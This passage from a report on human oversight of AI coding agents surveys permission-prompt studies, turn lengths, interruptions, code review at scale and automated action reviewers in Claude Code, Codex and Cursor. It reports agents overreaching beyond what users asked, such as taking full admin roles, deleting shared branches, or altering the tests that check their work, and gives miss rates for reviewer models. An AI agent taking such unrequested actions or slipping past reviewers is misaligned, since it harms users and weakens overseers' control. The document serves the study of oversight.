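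Most survey respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain administrator rights, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but users have to at least skim a request to notice that it is risky. Skimming can catch a visible `rm` or `sudo`, but it misses a deletion inside a Python script that looks like the 30 harmless Python commands before it.

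Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review the code an agent writes and how they approve the actions it takes. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even a thorough code review can miss a command that deletes data or reads a password file, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code.

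Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved without close review more often than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but a survey taken at a single point in time can't confirm this. The finding is evidence against the idea that users approve without close review because nobody has told them about the risks.

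The researchers discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, including 251 that respondents had finished too quickly. Many of those 251 probably came from bots or from people who only wanted the six-dollar payment. But if some came from real developers in a hurry, the survey excluded the people most likely to hurry through a permission prompt, and the 61% is too low.

### Approving what nobody asked for

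Agents that handle email, travel and payments also ask for approval from people who lack a software developer's technical knowledge. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well such people decide what to approve. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and in the other seven the agent overreached by going beyond what the user had asked for, for example by buying travel insurance when the task was to arrange a trip to the airport.

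One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. As described in the previous section, they mostly chose "ask". All three groups saw the same plain description of each action, with the amount or the recipient where there was one. The table shows how often participants approved the overreach when prompted about it.

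| Overreach | Asked about every action | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
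| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In the group with its own rules, 148 of 245 overreach actions went ahead. Participants explicitly approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Of the 35 people in the group, 33 approved at least one action that the task didn't call for.

The people who decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, refusing about 60% of the unrequested actions. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain English, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a second look. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is long enough to read a sentence and think about it. These were probably close to the best conditions a permission prompt will ever get, and people still approved about 40% of the unrequested actions.

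Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Many travellers would be glad of a call to confirm their flight, and approving a useful extra can be a deliberate choice. Without the airport call, the first group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. To separate whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted it, Yan asked participants before the day began how they would want an assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. In the group with its own rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Half the group did this at least once. Some may have changed their minds when they saw a specific request, but these approvals are hard to count as judgements that reflected what the person wanted.

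It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more, as Yan didn't collect participants' reasons. Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did were less opposed to it. People who set a rule to "ask" may also feel that the rule has already dealt with the danger.

The study has other limits. Yan worked alone, the money and messages weren't real, and late recruits all went into the group with its own rules instead of being assigned at random. The result held among participants recruited before that change. After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group was still statistically significantly less protected than the group that decided on every action, but not significantly less than the group with the screening model.

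After the session, participants rated how much control they had felt. The ratings were high in all three groups, and the people who let through the most overreach felt no less in control than the others.

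## How long agents run without a person, and what people check afterwards

A user who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong, or check the work after it finishes. Turn length is a rough measure of how long people leave the agent alone.

### How long a turn lasts

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed the turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn lasted from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds long and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

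The longest turns did get longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile, so a developer who gives an agent 50 instructions a day would see one about every 20 working days.

The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the doubling of its user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, notes that the figure recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. New users who mostly have short turns would lower the figure, just as they lower the shares of full auto-approve. Rapid growth may also have held the figure down in the autumn, in which case established users' longest turns grew faster than the published figure.

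Turn length depends on waiting time as well as the model's speed. If an agent spends six minutes writing a change and then waits 20 minutes for the project's tests, the turn lasts 26 minutes. A model that writes twice as fast would cut this to 23 minutes, and a test suite that takes five minutes would cut it from 26 to 11, though the user has delegated the same task in each case. Anthropic's post doesn't mention whether the clock keeps running while a permission prompt waits for an answer. If it does, a "long autonomous turn" could include time the agent spent waiting for the user.

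The number of actions an agent takes doesn't depend on how fast it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns and that each instruction sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. An instruction typically led to about five actions when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. Approving a permission prompt doesn't count as a new instruction, so a chain of ten actions can include several approvals.

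In the same study, a model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Step-by-step approval mostly covers execution decisions, which people usually leave to the agent.

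### Why Jellyfish's turns look longer

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports much longer runs. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, combined usage records from Claude Code with activity on GitHub, where many companies store their code. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile eight minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. In 1,000 such turns, the shortest 500 would take at most about eight hours in total, while the longest 50 would take at least about 11. The median therefore doesn't show how much of an agent's running time is spent in long turns.

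Part of the gap between 94 minutes and Anthropic's 45 probably comes from different definitions. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and includes idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, its researchers found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing no output. Jellyfish also hasn't separated sessions started by a person from those launched by a script, which have nobody to interrupt them.

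Jellyfish concludes that new models let agents run for longer, but its chart gives this only weak support. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile run time stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90, within the older model's range. People may have tried the new model on unusually long jobs and then gone back to their normal work.

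The study defines supervision as the percentage of turn time in which a human is involved, and counts 30% or less as low. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length, but in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns.

Some of this rise comes from how the measure is defined. Suppose a user spends one minute typing each instruction, a minute that counts towards the human share, and then does nothing until the agent stops.

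| Agent works for | Human share of the time | Jellyfish's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | Medium |
| 3 minutes | 25% | Low |
| 90 minutes | 1% | Low |

Long turns will nearly always be labelled "low supervision", because a turn ends when the user next types something. It is less clear why 17% of the longest turns did not get that label, since nobody should be typing for a third of a turn that ends at the first human input. Jellyfish says it condenses turns into sessions to analyse supervision, which may explain this.

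The measure also doesn't distinguish a user who is reading the agent's output as it appears from one who has gone home, because neither is typing. So the 83% shows that people rarely type during long turns, but not how many of them are watching.

### Interruptions and questions

Interruptions are better evidence that someone is watching at least some of the time. In Anthropic's February study, users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%.

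Interruptions and full auto-approve both rose with experience. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve actions one at a time and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring.

The same numbers would appear if experienced users noticed mistakes later. Say an agent is about to edit the wrong file. A user who approves each action manually sees the edit in a prompt and refuses it. A user who has approved edits in advance sees the result three minutes later and interrupts. The second user has interrupted more often without paying more attention. The time between a mistake and the interruption, and the number of mistakes that nobody interrupted, could separate the two explanations, but Anthropic hasn't published either.

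Longer chains of actions also give users more chances to interrupt. Sessions with task experts had about 2.4 times as many actions per instruction as those with novices, and experienced Claude Code users interrupted about 1.8 times as often per turn as beginners. These ratios compare different groups, since task expertise isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. But if experienced users' turns also contain more actions, they may not interrupt more often per action.

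People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

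*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a run taking abnormally long, which fits the 17% of interruptions above. Some also found that redirecting an agent midway didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the instruction and started again. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so they are weak evidence about users in general. Still, they are a reason not to assume that an experienced user who interrupts an agent has been following each step.

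The agent can also stop itself. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 11% of cases it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Because those requests for approval come from the model and not from the program's permission check, they can reach users who have switched permission prompts off, but nothing guarantees that the model will ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A question also helps only if someone is there to answer it, since the work waits until they do.

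Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise from 5% to 9%, which counts interruptions per turn and compares users with different amounts of experience, rather than following one company over time. If staff had intervened less because they had stopped caring, their results would probably not have improved. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and interventions per session would also fall if people had started splitting their work into shorter sessions.

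### Whether agents could work alone for longer

Anthropic concludes from these figures that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that agents could handle more autonomy than users give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily across several model releases. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release. The staff data also support this conclusion, since people intervened less and got better results. Anthropic compares its turn lengths with measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

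METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic cites a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In June it published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but described them as not robust.

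A time horizon measures human working time, while turn length measures how long the agent runs. The gap between a 16-hour horizon and a 45-minute turn therefore doesn't show that users are holding agents back by a factor of 20. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a seven-hour job in 42 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code could already contain tasks above Opus 4.5's horizon. Jellyfish confuses the two measures when it uses METR's trend to forecast that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

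An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, so users may prefer to leave it alone only with shorter jobs. METR also runs its tests without human interaction or real consequences, and Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable.

The evidence for an overhang is weaker without METR's. A seven-day average smooths out jumps, and so do differences in when people try new models. The staff results show that people and models did better together with fewer interventions, but this could mean that users kept pace with improving models.

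Users may also have good reasons for keeping turns short. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed broke large jobs into small pieces so that each result was easy to test and review. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to go completely hands-off, because the agent would make a technical decision in one part of the project, forget it, and decide differently hours later. In Anthropic's data, these developers would count as granting less autonomy than the model could handle, but they kept turns short to keep the work under control.

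If there was an overhang in February, a product change may since have shrunk it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about the automated reviewer, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. These interruptions seem to include the program's own permission prompts, so the figure can't be compared with the 5% and 9% above, which count the times a user stopped Claude. The post doesn't give the lengths in minutes, but it suggests that how long an agent works undisturbed depends heavily on the default setting, and that the February turn lengths are out of date.

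### Runs with nobody at the screen

Cloud agents run on a vendor's servers, so they keep working after the user closes their laptop. Scheduled agents start at a set time without anyone typing an instruction. A person can also start several agents in parallel on one machine, but can closely watch only one at a time.

Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. On 29 June 2026, 81% of its power users used subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job), compared with 15% of the middle group.

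Cursor defines these groups by how much text the models process for each user. Running several agents at once increases that amount, so people who do it tend to end up in the top group. The gap between the groups is therefore larger than it would be if Cursor had sorted people by, say, years of programming experience. The 25.2% figure is probably closer to ordinary use, though it too describes people in the more active half. The overlap between two chats can also be as short as a few seconds. OpenAI's staff use parallel agents more than almost anyone else, and more than a quarter of them ran five or more at once in one week of June.

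Cursor's figures show that people often give cloud agents further instructions between runs, and that long conversations lead to accepted code more often than single-turn ones. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn cloud conversations led to a pull request, a proposed code change that others can inspect before someone merges it into the shared project. More than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns did. Pull requests from the longer conversations were eventually merged slightly less often (59%, compared with 67%). Overall, about 22% of single-turn conversations ended in a merged change, compared with at least 47% of those with 12 or more turns. The conversations surely differ in other ways, since people may give up on a hopeless task after one try, or may only have asked a question.

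Individual users describe leaving agents alone for much longer. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, who usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. That seven-hour run was about nine times as long as Anthropic's 99.9th percentile from January. An engineer at Gusto, a software company for small businesses, has unattended jobs that compile his daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira.

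Anthropic chose these customers to promote a feature, so their examples can't show how common such runs are. The customers also limit the agent's autonomy. The Nuro engineer goes back to reviewing each item when Claude comments on a colleague's code, and his company forbids the most dangerous commands. Another Gusto employee checks every tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and otherwise works in bursts of about 20 minutes. Both seem to decide how closely to supervise based on who a mistake would affect.

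Nobody appears to have published what share of all agent work runs in the cloud or on a schedule. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its study of 400,000 sessions, though it called such use "a substantial share of activity". Its February figures on turn length also cover only interactive sessions. The best-known figures on how long agents run alone therefore leave out the runs that people designed to be unattended.

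### Checking the work afterwards

People who no longer approve each step and seldom watch may still inspect the result. Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, which the previous two sections cited on permission prompts, also asked how people oversee agents. Respondents could choose several answers.

| How respondents oversee agents | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt or redirect the agent while it works | 69.2% |
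| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

These answers overlap a lot, so some of the 40.2% who let an agent run surely also check the result, on the same job or on different ones. The 52.3% probably understates how many ever review finished work, since 73.9% of the survey's 115 respondents said elsewhere that they manually review an agent's changes. About three in ten still review step by step, but as one habit among several. Salerno and colleagues also found that people check less when they are in a hurry. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said he wouldn't read any of it, and would test it and ship it if it worked.

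Dhanorkar and colleagues sort oversight into four forms by when it happens. A developer can limit the agent beforehand through settings and standing instructions, agree on a plan with it, monitor it as it runs, and review its output. The researchers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect their questions. The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards.

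It was often less thorough than reading the code. Developers described several shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This depends on the tests being good, and an agent may have written or changed the tests itself.
- They skimmed summaries, lists of changes or the names of functions for anything odd.
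- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library, which is where they were least able to spot a mistake.

One developer read and approved every line of code because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes and demos, where a mistake would do little harm. The researchers see these shortcuts as practical adaptations rather than laziness, which seems right for a throwaway demo but is harder to accept for code that customers depend on.

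### What happens to review when there is more code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

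The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell. The last column of the table multiplies the new shares by 310 to show roughly how many pull requests each share represents for every 100 the company used to handle.

| | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number per 100 before | Number now, out of 310 |
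|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | about 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | about 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | about 99 |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 19 | about 260 |

People at this company were reviewing more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful reading, and the extra changes were either approved without comment or left to automated reviewers.

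A silent approval, like a click on a permission prompt, doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change. Human attention was spread thinner because there was so much more to review, not because reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular. After adjusting for author, month and size, the researchers found that AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing.

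He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed declined slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the lost human reviews had caught little that tests and automated reviewers missed, or the damage takes longer to appear. The reversal rate also wouldn't reflect code that works but becomes hard to maintain, or undiscovered security holes. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller changes. It also chose to let some changes skip human review, so the fall in review reflects company policy as much as individual habits.

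The gap is larger in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests in the same repositories over the same period. Of the merged pull requests that people wrote with an agent, 79.0% had no review or comment from any other person, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote without one.

Among contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, 87% of the merged changes made with an agent had no outside feedback. Newcomers' changes normally get the most scrutiny, as they did in the group without agents. The researchers suspect that people use agents for small, easy jobs, but they didn't compare the tasks. They also didn't check whether some "newcomers" were regular contributors using a second account.

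Their measure leaves out the author's own review. If a developer reads and corrects every line an agent has written before submitting it, the code still counts as unreviewed unless someone else comments. Project records don't show the author's review, which is the check that matters most for understanding what replaces step-by-step approval.

Changes that agents submitted from their own accounts were an exception in the same data. Only 83 of 4,751 such merged changes (1.7%) had no human feedback. Reviewers may look harder when they can see that an agent wrote the code, and may assume that a colleague who submits a change has already checked it. If the colleague was relying on the reviewer to check it, the code can be merged without anyone reading it.

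Other studies of pull requests seem to disagree about whether AI-written code gets more or less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do happen. It used the same collection of agent-written changes as Gao and colleagues, so the two results aren't independent. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

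These results can all be true. Long discussions on a minority of changes raise the average even if most changes get none, and a study of review conversations covers only changes that someone chose to review. More comments also don't always mean more scrutiny. Duma and colleagues found that people involved in AI-generated changes were often giving the agent further instructions rather than evaluating the code independently.

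The most automated teams have the most output to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also cite Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, which by Anthropic's definition means that a human supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of this without understanding the code.

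People find it hard to understand an agent's code after it is written. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose team went from writing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. It also cites an experiment in which people using coding agents got further on a first task but understood the code less well, and lost most of their advantage when they had to extend it without the agent. In Jellyfish's data, the longest turns with little human input added about 11,800 lines each on average. That gives a reviewer about 180 times as many lines to check as the median AI-authored pull request in He and colleagues' study, which changed 66.

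Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work instead of counting reviews. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, development of that work would stop until they could. No AI company appears to require this yet. The audits would take up experts' time, though auditing only a sample would limit how much.

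Even a perfect review of the code can miss actions that leave no trace in it, such as the deletion of the cache folder in the first section's example. A reviewer could find these actions in a log of the session, if the tool keeps one. In Salerno's survey, 67.0% of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or record of actions, while 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

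## When another model does the approving

The check before a risky step doesn't have to come from a person. Delegated approval leaves it to an automated reviewer.

When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewer blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. Bypass mode has no such check, so Claude Code would not have compared the role with the request.

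A reviewer also has to infer what the user meant from what they typed, whereas a user reading approval prompts already knows. Anthropic gives the example of a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a codebase). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The instruction didn't specify whether the user meant only the copies on their own laptop, so Anthropic designed the reviewer to block the deletion.

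Users therefore make some decisions through their instructions that they used to make by answering prompts. In Claude Code, if a user types "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. Lifting a block takes a more specific instruction. "You can force-push" has no effect, because the user has to name the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. A restriction can also be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends that users who need a guarantee set a rule forbidding the command.

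### What the user sees

In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, the agent reads and edits files inside the project without asking the user, and most other actions go to the reviewer, as in the first section's example. The user can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one so that the agent may try it again. If repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts, approving the action in the prompt turns automated review on again.

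In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user in a few cases, such as the first time the agent reads a file outside the project folder or when a command matches a rule the user wrote to require a prompt. But auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which were one of the few ways an agent could bring its user back in the middle of a long turn.

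Codex's Auto-review handles only the agent's requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays just as strict. After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer alternative or ask the user. The user can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. The user still approves access to each desktop application that Codex operates.

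Cursor's Auto-review checks the user's list of allowed commands first, then tries the sandbox, and sends whatever is left to the reviewer. The reviewer can allow the action, suggest another approach or show the user an ordinary prompt.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, edits in the project, narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox permits | Listed commands, anything that can run in the sandbox |
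| Goes to the reviewer | Most other actions | Requests to leave the sandbox | Everything else |
| When the person regains control | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, when Codex stops the turn | When the reviewer passes an action to the user |

The limits in Claude Code and Codex catch an agent that keeps trying things the reviewer refuses. They don't help with a harmful action that the reviewer mistakenly allows, because an allowed action doesn't count towards any limit.

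### How often the reviewers are wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its reviewer had mistakenly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions, or about one in 250, in a set of 10,000 real actions by its own staff. In the first section's example, where 11 of 40 tool calls went to the reviewer, the developer would see a mistaken block about once in 23 jobs. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 reviewed actions for mistaken blocks alone to reach the limit of twenty. Three in a row could happen much sooner, because an agent that retries a similar command is likely to be blocked by the same mistake. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

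The reviewer did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It let through nine of 52 real cases (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those were also harder for the reviewer to spot, its real miss rate would be higher than 17%. Anthropic's August experiment gives some reason to expect this, since the dangerous commands that got past the reviewer were also the ones that testers refused least often.

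In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

This explains Anthropic's remark that careful manual reviewers might do worse by switching. Suppose an agent attempts 100 overeager actions. A user in bypass mode lets all 100 through, so a model reviewer that misses 17 is a large improvement. A user who reads every prompt and refuses 95 lets five through, and would let through about 17 after switching. Switching therefore blocks more of these actions only for users who refuse fewer than 83. Most people probably refuse far fewer than that, since the paid testers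 in the August experiment refused fewer than 14 in 100 dangerous commands, although the commands in the two tests differed. The model reviewer's most common mistake is misjudging what the user agreed to, which a careful user already knows.

Careful approval takes time, though, and the same developer would have to answer 18 prompts for the job in the example. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who would otherwise switch off the prompts, and to careful users for tasks where the extra safety wasn't worth the effort. By August it had made auto mode the default for both groups, arguing that the typical user reviews badly. That may well be true, but a careful user who never opens the settings now gets auto mode, which Anthropic had called a possible step backwards for them.

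OpenAI reports how much less often Auto-review interrupts people. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it sees. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

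| What happened to the action | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused it and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused it and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone, compared with three under Auto-review. For jobs of 40 tool calls, that means about one stop every 80 jobs instead of about three prompts per job. The ratio depends heavily on the sandbox, which handled 93% of all actions before a person or reviewer had to look at them. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratio would differ in other environments.

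The 99% approval rate is no easier to interpret than the 97% for human users. OpenAI measured it on actions its staff had already approved, so it shows that the reviewer seldom refuses what people accept. If the staff were approving by habit, the reviewer's agreement with them proves little. A separate test on invented overeager cases is more informative. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them, missing about one in ten. That miss rate looks better than Anthropic's 17%, but invented cases may be easier to recognise than ones from real work.

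Cursor's reviewer interrupts the user in about 7% of chats, and Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it sees. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Cursor's 4% includes justified blocks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only mistaken ones. Cursor's reviewer also sees only the actions left over after the user's list and the sandbox. At Gusto, the business-software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block, though most of those blocks needn't have interrupted anyone.

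### How automated review became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in the last week of March 2026, first as an opt-in preview for customers on its Team plan. It reached individual subscribers on the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In the first week of June, Anthropic added it as an option for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

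OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April. It presented the new mode as an alternative to the two existing ones and doesn't seem to have made it the default. By June, Cursor had made its own version the default for new users, while existing users had to opt in.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. It exempted Enterprise customers at first to give their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic extended the default on 25 September to interactive sessions through other cloud providers and to users who had turned telemetry off, and on 28 September to every plan and provider, including Enterprise.

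Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual approval mode, as do runs that a script launches without a person present. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless a rule or another mechanism allows it. Some scripted runs started in auto mode for a time in the autumn, until Anthropic reversed this. Administrators can also set a different starting mode for their staff or remove auto mode.

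Users who had already chosen a different default keep it, though on the Pro, Max and Team plans Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. This extends delegated approval beyond programming tools to people who may not know shell commands. Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

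Anthropic justified the August change mainly on safety grounds. It cited its experiment with paid testers and a comparison in which 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm, against 6.3% of manually approved ones. It also reported that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. But those users had chosen auto mode, so they may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic about agents.

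### Users who wanted to keep their own lists

Some users who had chosen to approve every command outside a fixed list openly objected to Cursor's change. The approval card had a pre-ticked box that moved them to Auto-review when they clicked Run. The user who started the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* wrote that he always kept a close eye on commands. He said that on 30 June his editor began running them without approval, and one deleted a database. He had since changed the setting back at least ten times. His account is the only evidence for the deletion, and it doesn't identify the command.

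Another user in the thread relied on the list for "tight control over terminal commands" and argued that Cursor should never pre-select the change, especially for people who had explicitly chosen otherwise. Part of the complaint in *Run mode not respected* was that a choice made in the main settings should hold whatever happens in a chat window. The user who posted it warned that companies might stop using Cursor over this.

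Cursor's staff replied that the box was "an intentional nudge". They wrote that Auto-review doesn't run everything, because unknown or risky commands still have to pass the list, the sandbox or the reviewer. The writer of another reply argued that Auto-review is safer for most people who use a list, because they click Run on every command without thinking. The writer accepted that the user who complained didn't do this, and pointed out that he could turn the suggestion off. Unticking the box once also stops Cursor from ticking it again. The last user to post in the thread couldn't find the box or the option to turn off the suggestion.

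Cursor gave no figures for how many list users click without thinking. Anthropic's experiment makes the claim believable, but it is stronger evidence for offering Auto-review than for switching people through a box they may not notice. The box also switches users who study the command but overlook the box beside it. They lose the prompts they were reading and may go on believing that nothing runs without their approval. In its launch note, Cursor told anyone who wanted strict control to stay with the list and approve calls themselves.

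Claude Code is clearer here, because answering "yes" to a command leaves the mode unchanged and switching to auto mode is a separate option. When Claude presents a plan, however, the first option both approves the plan and starts auto mode, and a user who wants to check each edit has to choose the second.

### What usage data can still show

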